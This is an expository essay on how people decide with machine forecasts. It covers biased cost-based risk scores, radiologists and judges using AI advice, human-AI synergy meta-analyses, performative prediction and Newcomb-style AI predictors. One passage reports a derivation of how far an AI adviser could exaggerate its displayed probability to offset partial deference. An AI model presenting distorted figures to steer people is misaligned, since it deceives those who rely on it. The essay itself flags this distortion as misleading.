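A hospital also has to choose which forecasts to display. To avoid interrupting doctors too often, it might show an alert only when the forecast is above 0.20. The doctor would then not be alerted to the first patient, whose forecast is 0.15, even though treatment would be the better choice. Even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated and free of any weighting, the alert would apply the lorry driver's cut-off to everyone.

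### A health score that predicted cost

The most important choice is often what to predict. Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used score at a large hospital, using data on about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for its programme and asked doctors to consider others with above-average scores.

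The score forecast how much each patient's care would cost, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score needed for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The health system spent about 1,800 dollars less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Because the predictor learned from this spending, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, although race was not one of its inputs.

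Checking the forecasts against later costs would not have revealed the problem. Even multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group, tests a forecast only against the outcome someone chose to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the scores with a different outcome, the patients' health.

They then trained new predictors on the same data, each with a different target. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 27 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the score's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the disparity in illness by 84 per cent.

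There were practical reasons to predict cost. Hospitals already record it in dollars for every patient, and one aim of these programmes is to save money. An insurer setting next year's budget would want this forecast. But cost was the wrong choice for a programme meant to help the sickest patients, and deciding what a programme is for is a question of values. Counting chronic illnesses is also a choice, since it gives mild and severe conditions the same weight. The count also doesn't show who would benefit most from extra help. Finding that out would require a causal forecast.

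Agrawal and colleagues left the choice of what to predict out of their model and suggested it as a subject for further research. Including it changes the division of labour. People still supply the values, but the developer who chose to predict cost, or the laboratory that classified the borderline cases, may have supplied them years before the doctor met the patient. The doctor then adds a second set of values.

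The simple division holds best at the final step. If a forecast predicts the right outcome and its output really is a probability, people with different values can apply their own cut-offs to it, as the two patients did with 0.15. Changing the cut-off could not have fixed the cost score, because a lower cut-off admits more patients but leaves them in the same order. Someone who wanted to give the sickest patients priority needed a different forecast, and to ask for one they had to know that the existing score predicted cost.

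## What happens when people decide with machine advice

An ideal doctor would provably decide better with the hospital's software if it forecast the right outcome with well-calibrated probabilities and the doctor knew how much the patient minded each loss. But real doctors and judges often gain nothing from accurate advice, and some do worse with it.

### Why free information should not hurt

The quick test flags a third of patients. Before the test, every patient's estimated probability of infection is 0.056. Afterwards, it is 0.15 for flagged patients and 0.008 for the rest. If the test is free, it reduces the average loss per patient from 5.6 to 3.9.

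The expected utility of the doctor's best choice at any probability p is

V(p) = max(−10, −100p)

The doctor could always ignore the test and wait, which would lose 5.6 on average, as before. Choosing the better action after each result can't do worse than that, and does better here because a flag changes the choice:

(1/3) × V(0.15) + (2/3) × V(0.008) = −3.9, compared with V(0.056) = −5.6

So free information never lowers the expected utility of a person who follows Bayes' rule and has fixed utilities. The British statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof in 1967. In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell had shown that one source of information is at least as useful as another to everybody, whatever their utilities, exactly when the second is equivalent to a noisier copy of the first.

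The guarantee applies only to averages, since most flagged patients still get pointless treatment. It also assumes that the forecast doesn't change the outcome it predicts.

### Advice that stops a useful check

Doctors who see a forecast can usually order more tests before they decide, but tests cost money. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who receives advice, updates by Bayes' rule, chooses how much more information to buy and then acts. Information that removes more uncertainty costs more, and the person wants the best payoff after subtracting that cost. Chen and colleagues judge only the final action, because others often evaluate a decision without seeing the effort behind it.

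In their main example, 30 per cent of patients have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, 60 per cent have a condition that makes treatment harmful, and 10 per cent have a severe condition that treatment helps a lot. Not treating has a payoff of 0. For 1,000 patients, the model gives these results:

| Condition | Patients | Payoff from treating each | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
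|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |
| Total payoff | | | 364 | 300 |

Treating everyone would have a total payoff of −1,200, so a doctor without advice checks each patient first. The checks find most of the severe cases and many of the mild ones. They reduce the total payoff by 244, from 364 to 120.

Now suppose an AI system identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those 100 patients. Treatment would help a third of the remaining 900 a little and harm the rest. Checking them further is no longer worth the cost, so the doctor stops, and the 133 patients with mild conditions who would otherwise have been treated are not. The total payoff before costs falls by 17.6 per cent, but the doctor's payoff after costs rises from 120 to 300.

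The advice was perfectly accurate and the doctor made no mistake. If the 244 for checks is the doctor's time, the patients are worse off, but if they pay for the tests themselves, they are better off. The system's developer could also have raised the total payoff to 600 by designing the alert to separate the patients whom treatment helps from those whom it harms.

Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible states, as in the infection example, advice never lowers the average quality of the final choice, though it may lead the doctor to check less. There is only one distinction to check in that case, whereas with three or more states, advice can settle one distinction and leave too little reason to investigate another.

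Improving advice can make decisions worse. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice lowers the quality of decisions, they can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which quality first falls and then rises. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower quality, because people use it more and check less. These are mathematical possibilities, and the model provides no evidence of how often they occur. A hospital could look for the problem by recording whether doctors order fewer follow-up tests once they have the software.

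### How much weight people give advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and ask for a final answer. They then calculate the weight w that fits

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

A doctor who first estimates a probability of 0.05, sees a forecast of 0.15 and ends at 0.08 has given the forecast a weight of 0.3. The best weight depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If they are independent and equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If they are still independent but the forecast's typical error is half as large as the doctor's, it is 0.8.

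People usually adjust their judgments toward advice less than they should. They know their own reasons but not the adviser's, they may stay too close to their first judgment, and they may overrate themselves. They are more likely to rely too much on advice when a task is hard. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast figures for a city in an online game. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they still gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. That could be too much or too little, depending on how good their forecasts were.

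An adviser who expects people to move only partway toward the advice can exaggerate it. Liu and Sinchaisri derive the best amount of exaggeration. By their formula, if the doctor starts at a probability of 0.05 and gives the software a weight of 0.5, the software has to display 0.25 for the doctor to end at 0.15. The doctor's estimate would then be right, but the displayed number would no longer be a forecast, and it would mislead a doctor who learned to trust it fully.

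People may also rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Some loss of trust is reasonable, but people can overdo it. Suppose a doctor who is right in 65 per cent of cases thinks a new system is right in either 90 or 70 per cent, with equal probability. After the system makes one error, the lower figure is three times as likely as the higher one by Bayes' rule. The doctor should now expect the system to be right in 75 per cent of cases instead of 80, which is still better than the doctor's own 65. In other experiments, however, people have preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person.

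In real workplaces, people's reliance on machine advice can change a lot over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses data from more than 100,000 scans to follow nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

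The radiologists may have learned that the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. We can't tell which from the agreement rates. Patient mortality did not change, even though each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. That is only partly reassuring, because mortality depends on many things besides how well someone reads a scan.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

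Advice can also mislead people who don't notice that it repeats what they already know. Suppose the quick test flags a patient, and the doctor triples the odds of infection from 1:17 to 3:17, a probability of 0.15. The software then displays 0.15, based on the same test, so its forecast adds no new information. If the doctor treats it as fresh evidence and triples the odds again, they become 9:17, a probability of 0.35. The lorry driver, whose cut-off is 0.20, would then get a treatment he should not have.

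Someone can double count advice and underweight it at the same time. If the doctor gave the repeated evidence half its usual weight, by multiplying the odds by √3 instead of 3, the result would be 0.23, still above the lorry driver's cut-off.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. They saw each X-ray either alone or with an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but was never given the clinical history. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

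The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. When participants saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history did improve their accuracy. The AI's predictions helped when its confidence was high and did harm when its confidence was low. They also made unsure participants more accurate and confident participants less accurate.

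Underweighting alone could not have caused the harm. A radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, ends up between their original estimate and the correct one. If the new estimate crosses the cut-off for a diagnosis, the correct estimate is across it too, so every change of diagnosis is an improvement. Double counting can push the estimate beyond the correct one, so a radiologist may change a right answer to a wrong one. The model that best fitted the data included both errors.

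Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that radiologists reason badly in general. The participants may have updated their beliefs correctly but started from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked, in which case training could help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

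Judges, too, often decide against the advice they receive. In one trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment 70 per cent of the time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what was, as far as its authors knew, the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with a language model would have made them less accurate.

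These are averages, and some judges are better than others at overruling the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although having such an address only weakly predicted misconduct. Both groups relied on facts the algorithm did not use, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, but only the better judges chose facts that mattered. With so few judges, the comparison is only suggestive.

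### Whether a person and a machine beat the better of the two

A machine's advice can be useful in two senses. Augmentation means that a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. Green and Chen (2019) found augmentation but not synergy. In their experiment, people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but much less accurately than the score itself.

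Augmentation without synergy is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (no synergy, g = −0.23).

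The same team now runs an automated analysis in which AI agents find new experiments, read them and extract the numbers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results from 420 papers as of October 2026:

| Analysis | People with AI, against people alone | People with AI, against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.64 (370 results) | −0.23 (370 results) |
| 2026 | 0.53 (1,955 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

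On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 2026 figures mean that people with machine advice would score about 8 points higher than people alone, and about 5 points lower than either people alone or the machine alone, whichever is better. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that this shortfall has grown, because the confidence intervals overlap a lot.

The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models, and excludes simple predictive models. It extends the earlier result to a different technology but doesn't directly update the evidence on risk scores. The two analyses share almost no experiments, so the pattern found in both is more credible. But fewer than one in ten of the 2026 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so for the rest nobody can tell whether the AI would have done better without the person. The automated process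 may also make errors, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

Comparing with the better of the two is also slightly unfair. If a person and a machine are equally good and an experiment measures each 50 times, one will appear better by chance, and its score will be about 0.08 standard deviations too high on average. This bias is too small to explain a shortfall of 0.35.

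The 2024 analysis found that the result depended strongly on who was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
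|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, will struggle to tell when the machine has misjudged a review. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence on the judges whose success at overruling the machine depended on noticing the right facts.

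The type of task mattered as well. A 2024 study found that combinations of people and machines fell short when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and had a small, statistically uncertain advantage when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Most decisions that forecasts support are choices from a fixed set of options.

### When overruling the machine helps

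Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what synergy requires. They consider yes-or-no diagnoses in which a doctor gives an opinion, sees the AI's opinion and then makes a final decision. Suppose that the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. The final decisions can then differ from the AI's only where the doctor overrules it, so

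final accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides

Similarly, the final decisions are more accurate than the doctor's first opinions if the doctor gives way to the AI correctly more often than incorrectly. The two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for synergy. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor overall, the condition on overrides is sufficient alone.

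This is close to bookkeeping, and it doesn't explain how to get doctors to overrule the AI well, but it shows what a hospital should count. It also shows why always trusting whichever party is more accurate overall can't produce synergy. Someone who knows that the AI is right 73 per cent of the time and the doctor 81 per cent still doesn't know which of them is right about a particular patient.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of the doctors' overrides that were right.

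| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

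Synergy occurred in the last three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and most overrides were wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it.

At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. When a doctor and a more accurate AI disagree, the AI is usually right, so even overrides chosen at random would mostly be wrong. For the knee scans, the doctor's first opinion was right in 44 per cent of the disagreements, and 46 per cent of the overrides were right, so the doctors could barely tell when to override the AI. For growths in the large bowel, the figures were 58 and 79 per cent, so those doctors could often recognise the AI's mistakes.

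The last two studies in the table used a real AI system. The other five used simulated advice, and the doctors in them were worse at overruling it. A real system's mistakes may be easier to recognise, perhaps because it fails on images that look unusual. Two studies are too few to establish this, but if it is true, experiments with simulated advice underestimate what doctors can contribute.

### Dividing cases, withholding advice and narrowing the options

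If people are bad at combining machine advice with their own judgment, a hospital can arrange the work so that they do it less often, for example by dividing the cases. Suppose an AI is confident about 60 of 100 scans and gets 95 per cent of those right, compared with 85 per cent for a radiologist. On the other 40, the AI gets 60 per cent right and the radiologist 75 per cent. Either alone would read 81 scans correctly. If the AI reads the scans it is confident about and the radiologist reads the rest, they get 87 right.

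Agarwal and colleagues estimated that, given the cost of radiologists' time, most cases in their data should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI advice, although that number would rise considerably if radiologists combined the information correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and synergy in experiments that divided the work between people and AI. They warn that these experiments may differ from others in further ways, so the finding is a reason to test dividing the work but doesn't prove that it helps.

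Dividing cases changes who decides. In the example, nobody reviews the 60 scans that the AI reads, so for those patients the system is no longer decision support. The software also determines which cases the radiologist sees.

In the radiology experiment, predictions did harm when the AI was unsure, so a hospital could show only the confident ones and keep the radiologist in charge of the other cases. The radiologist would have to know about this policy, because a missing prediction would mean that the AI was unsure. Someone would also have to set the confidence cut-off, which would affect patients in the same way as any other hidden cut-off.

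Another approach is for the software to give a short list of options instead of one answer. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for doing this, uses past cases to set the length of each list so that, say, 95 per cent of the lists contain the right answer. Campagner and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and colleagues on using this method to achieve synergy. Suppose a doctor picks the right diagnosis from ten possibilities 70 per cent of the time, and from a list of three 85 per cent of the time when the right one is there. The lists would raise the doctor's accuracy to 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81 per cent. But if the doctor must choose from the list, one patient in twenty can't get the right diagnosis.

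Adding explanations is a more popular idea, but the evidence for it is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from showing people explanations or the AI's confidence, while the 2026 analysis found more augmentation when the AI's output came with an explanation. Campagner and colleagues warn that explanations can persuade people to defer more to the AI. They recommend information that helps a doctor decide whether to rely on a particular prediction, such as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

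### Decisions without a correct answer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which researchers could grade the answers, but the grade may not measure the quality of a decision. At a forecast of 0.15, treatment was the better choice for the patient in the original infection example but not for the lorry driver. If neither turned out to be infected, researchers who graded decisions by the final diagnosis would give the doctor the same grade for treating either of them.

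In other decisions, people disagree about what the problem is. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, contrast chess and weather forecasting, where the goal is fairly clear, with city planning and healthcare allocation, where the goal is politically disputed. They argue that an evaluation should also consider whether people keep their skills, whether they can still make their own choices or merely approve the machine's, and whether anyone can trace who contributed what to a decision. The meta-analyses don't measure these things, and they leave out tasks that neither a person nor a machine could do alone.

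In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people what kind of advice they wanted. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because going would show care, another recommended it because going would help the person's reputation, and the third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not exhausting oneself.

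When asked whose advice they would seek, participants most often chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour (40 per cent of cases). In 31 per cent of cases they chose the adviser that shared their values and recommended the option those values seemed to favour, and in 29 per cent they chose the one that recommended that option but did not share their values. So when an adviser recommended the option that participants' values favoured, its reasons made no detectable difference to how often they chose it. Participants may have wanted to hear the best case for the other option, based on values they shared. The study did not measure whether the advice changed their minds, and the predictions of what they would have decided, which came from a questionnaire, may have been wrong for some of them.

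The preference for the third adviser disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates. They could also refuse to use any adviser, and did so in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only give advice, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. Participants with stronger values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

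## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Good's proof that free information can't hurt assumes that a forecast leaves the event itself alone. Forecasts about people often don't. Suppose a widely trusted predictor publishes a probability q that a certain bank will fail this month. A higher figure leads more depositors to withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

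If the predictor publishes 0.2, the true probability is 0.32, and if it publishes 0.9, the true probability is 0.74. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the true probability. These forecasts are performative, meaning that publishing or using them changes the probability of what they forecast. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

The idea is much older than machine learning. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern's work on economic forecasting in 1928. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that failed because a rumour made its depositors panic, and called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

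Some reactions produce several fixed points. Suppose a bank's depositors ignore any forecast of failure below 0.5 but rush to withdraw their money after a higher one, so that the probability of failure is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would then each be correct if issued, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, even though the choice largely determines whether the bank survives and the depositors would much prefer the first.

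Other reactions leave no fixed point. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 0.5, the true chance might be 0.2 after such a forecast and 0.8 after a lower one. Every forecast of at least 0.5 would then be too high, and every lower forecast would be too low. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one fixed point exists if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast.

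### Stable and optimal predictors

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption openly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. In the first bank example, the expected Brier penalty is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)) = 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q²

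The expected score is highest, and therefore worst, when q is 0.5. That forecast scores 0.25, even though it is the only one that matches the probability it produces. Forecasts of 0 and 1 get the best expected score, 0.20. A forecast of 1 is wrong, because the bank still has a 0.2 chance of surviving, but it makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen after making it. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's effect on the event is limited, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They also prove that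 no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the standard definitions. Let L(a, b) be the average penalty that predictor b would get on the cases that arise when people use predictor a. Then

- predictor a is stable if L(a, a) ≤ L(a, b) for every predictor b
- predictor a is optimal if L(a, a) ≤ L(b, b) for every predictor b

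A stable predictor has the lowest penalty of any predictor in the world that its own use creates, so retraining it on the new data would produce the same predictor. An optimal predictor has the lowest penalty when each predictor is scored in the world that it creates. In the first bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a loan. Suppose a bank charges a higher interest rate when it forecasts a higher risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. If the forecast probability of default is q, let the true probability be 0.6 + 0.2q. The stable forecast is 0.75, because 75 per cent of borrowers then default, and its expected penalty is 0.188. The optimal forecast is 0.83, with an expected penalty of 0.183. It overstates the risk, since only 77 per cent of borrowers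 default, but it scores better because the higher interest rate causes more defaults, which makes the outcome more predictable.

In practice, developers deal with changed data by retraining. A bank that started with a forecast of 0.60 would see 72 per cent of these borrowers default. If it retrained and forecast 0.72, it would see 74.4 per cent default, and further rounds would bring the forecast to 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the penalty function is suitably curved and a small change in the predictor changes the data only slightly. The stable and optimal predictors are also close together when people react weakly.

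When people react strongly to forecasts, retraining may never settle on a stable one. If a forecast of q makes the chance of a traffic jam 1 − q, a forecast of 0.2 leads to jams on 80 per cent of days. Retraining then raises the forecast to 0.8, which leads to jams on 20 per cent of days, and the next retraining returns it to 0.2. A forecast of 0.5 would have matched the actual rate of jams. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes convergence results for several predictors that retrain at the same time and for users who lose trust after bad forecasts.

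Stability means only that the forecasts match the outcomes they lead to. In the example of the panicking depositors, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both stable, and retraining would keep whichever one the predictor started with.

### Accurate models that harm patients

The same thing can happen in a hospital. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre reserves it for patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it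 would help.

Here is the example with invented numbers:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the centre follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but there is an improvement in the AUC, which measures how well the model separates survivors from non-survivors. The AUC improves because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and using it widened the gap between their outcomes and those of other patients.

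A calibration check would detect the error, because the model gave these patients a 0.40 chance of survival and only 20 per cent survived. The usual response would be to retrain the model. The new version would forecast 0.20 and be perfectly calibrated, and the centre would continue to withhold the treatment. The harmful model would then be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' terms.

A useful model can look worse after a hospital starts using it. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. If doctors treat the high-risk group and only 10 of them have heart attacks, both groups have the same rate, and the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would stop using it, even though the treatment it guided had prevented 20 heart attacks.

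Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatments. If outcomes after deployment still match the model's forecasts, in every group either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. This result applies only to forecasts of outcomes that treatment can affect, so it doesn't cover the infection example, where the software predicts whether a patient is already infected.

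The proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no measurement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues support the proofs with simulations but no patient data, so their work doesn't show how many hospitals have such models. They advise measuring patients' outcomes as well as the forecasts' accuracy. The best test would be a trial that randomly chooses which doctors can use the model, then compares how their patients fare.

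### Newcomb's problem

A forecast can also be about the decision maker's own choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle about such forecasts, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You are offered two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. Yesterday, a highly reliable predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in box B if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left box B empty if it forecast that you would take both.

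Evidential decision theory calculates an option's expected utility from the probabilities of the outcomes given that you choose it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and utility is measured in dollars, the results are

only box B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000

The evidential answer is therefore to take only box B. The causal answer is to take both boxes, because in causal decision theory only the effects of a choice count, and nothing you do now can change whether the predictor filled box B. If p is your credence that the million is there, taking only box B is worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever p is.

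Supporters of the evidential answer point out that people who take only box B usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000. Supporters of the causal answer reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly. They argue that someone who takes both boxes and finds box B empty never had $1 million to gain, and took the most that was available.

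The hospital's drug records favour the causal theory. Treated patients died more often because doctors mostly treated the severely ill. Withholding the drug would be evidence that a patient was less ill, but it would not make the patient less ill. Evidential theorists reply that a doctor who is deciding already knows what is prompting the decision, such as how ill the patient looks. Once the doctor takes this into account, the choice provides no further evidence about severity. This reply is harder to make in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may have detected something about you that you can't detect yourself. Philosophers still disagree about the right answer to that problem.

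### People who think an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested how people choose in a small-stakes version of the problem. Box A held a guaranteed 1 dollar, and box B held either 3 dollars or nothing. In the main experiments, some participants read that an AI system had forecast their choice and that the forecast determined what was in box B. Others read that a random device had determined what was in it. The four studies had 1,305 participants in total.

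In the first study, 41 per cent of the AI group took only box B, giving up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 per cent of the random group. In the second, 42 to 45 per cent did so with the AI, compared with 15.3 per cent in the random group. Chatting with a language model beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI. If 15.3 per cent of people would give it up without an AI, 38 per cent would do so with one at that odds ratio.

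No AI had predicted anything. In the first study, for example, the software always gave the same forecast, that the participant would take only box B, so anyone who did so got 3 dollars instead of 4. The resulting loss in the AI groups' average earnings depends on the supposed forecast, and would be 10.7 per cent if box B were always full and 42.9 per cent if it were always empty.

Evidential reasoning doesn't fully explain the results, though Naito and Shirado think the mention of an AI led people to reason this way. With these payoffs, the evidential calculation favours taking only box B if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time, but participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $1.86 for taking only box B and $2.14 for taking both. People who took only box B also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate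 than the others did. Some of them said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected, but if the AI expects someone to take both boxes, taking only box B is the one choice that pays nothing. Confusion and a taste for gambling may therefore account for part of the effect.

The third study replaced the boxes with everyday situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to make a job offer, based on a forecast of whether the candidate will go to interviews elsewhere. The candidate must then decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such situations, participants gave up the extra option in 10.6 per cent of cases when there was no forecast, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had. Forecasts by human experts therefore also had the effect, and it was larger than with AI forecasts. The choices were hypothetical, with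 no money at stake.

In the last study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the software always forecast that they would take both boxes. The share who took only box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6 per cent in the fifth. Naito and Shirado compare this with 15.3 per cent in the random group of the second study and conclude that the effect outlasted five failed predictions. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because participants had seen at most four results when they made their fifth choice, and the forecast failed only in rounds when they took box B alone. The comparison group also came from a different study and played only once.

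Over the five rounds, the software's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its forecasts never changed. Accuracy rose because some participants learned to take both boxes, as the software had forecast. Someone who looked only at the accuracy might have thought the software was learning to predict people.

### Predicting one's own choice

Participants in these experiments didn't know what the AI had forecast. If software shows its forecast to a doctor who is determined to do the opposite, the forecast will always be wrong, as it was with the drivers. Most doctors aren't determined to do the opposite, so they might learn something about themselves from the forecast. Whether they can use it while they are still deciding depends on whether a person can assign a probability to a choice they haven't yet made.

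The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that people can't predict their own choices while they are deliberating. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If rational people were certain that they would choose rationally, they would give every inferior option a probability of zero. In Levi's view, an option that people are certain not to take isn't a real option, so they would have nothing left to decide.

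Spohn's argument concerns bets, which Ramsey used to measure credences. In the infection example, the doctor's expected utility is −10 for treating and −15 for waiting. Suppose someone offers to sell the doctor a ticket worth 20 units if the doctor waits. With the ticket, waiting is worth 5, which is 15 better than treating without it, so a doctor who cared only about this total would pay up to 15. By Ramsey's method, that price implies a credence of 15/20, or 0.75, that the doctor will wait. But a ticket worth 10 would give a credence of 0.5, and one worth 5 would give zero. The prices depend on how much it takes to change the doctor's mind, so they don't measure how likely the doctor thinks each choice is.

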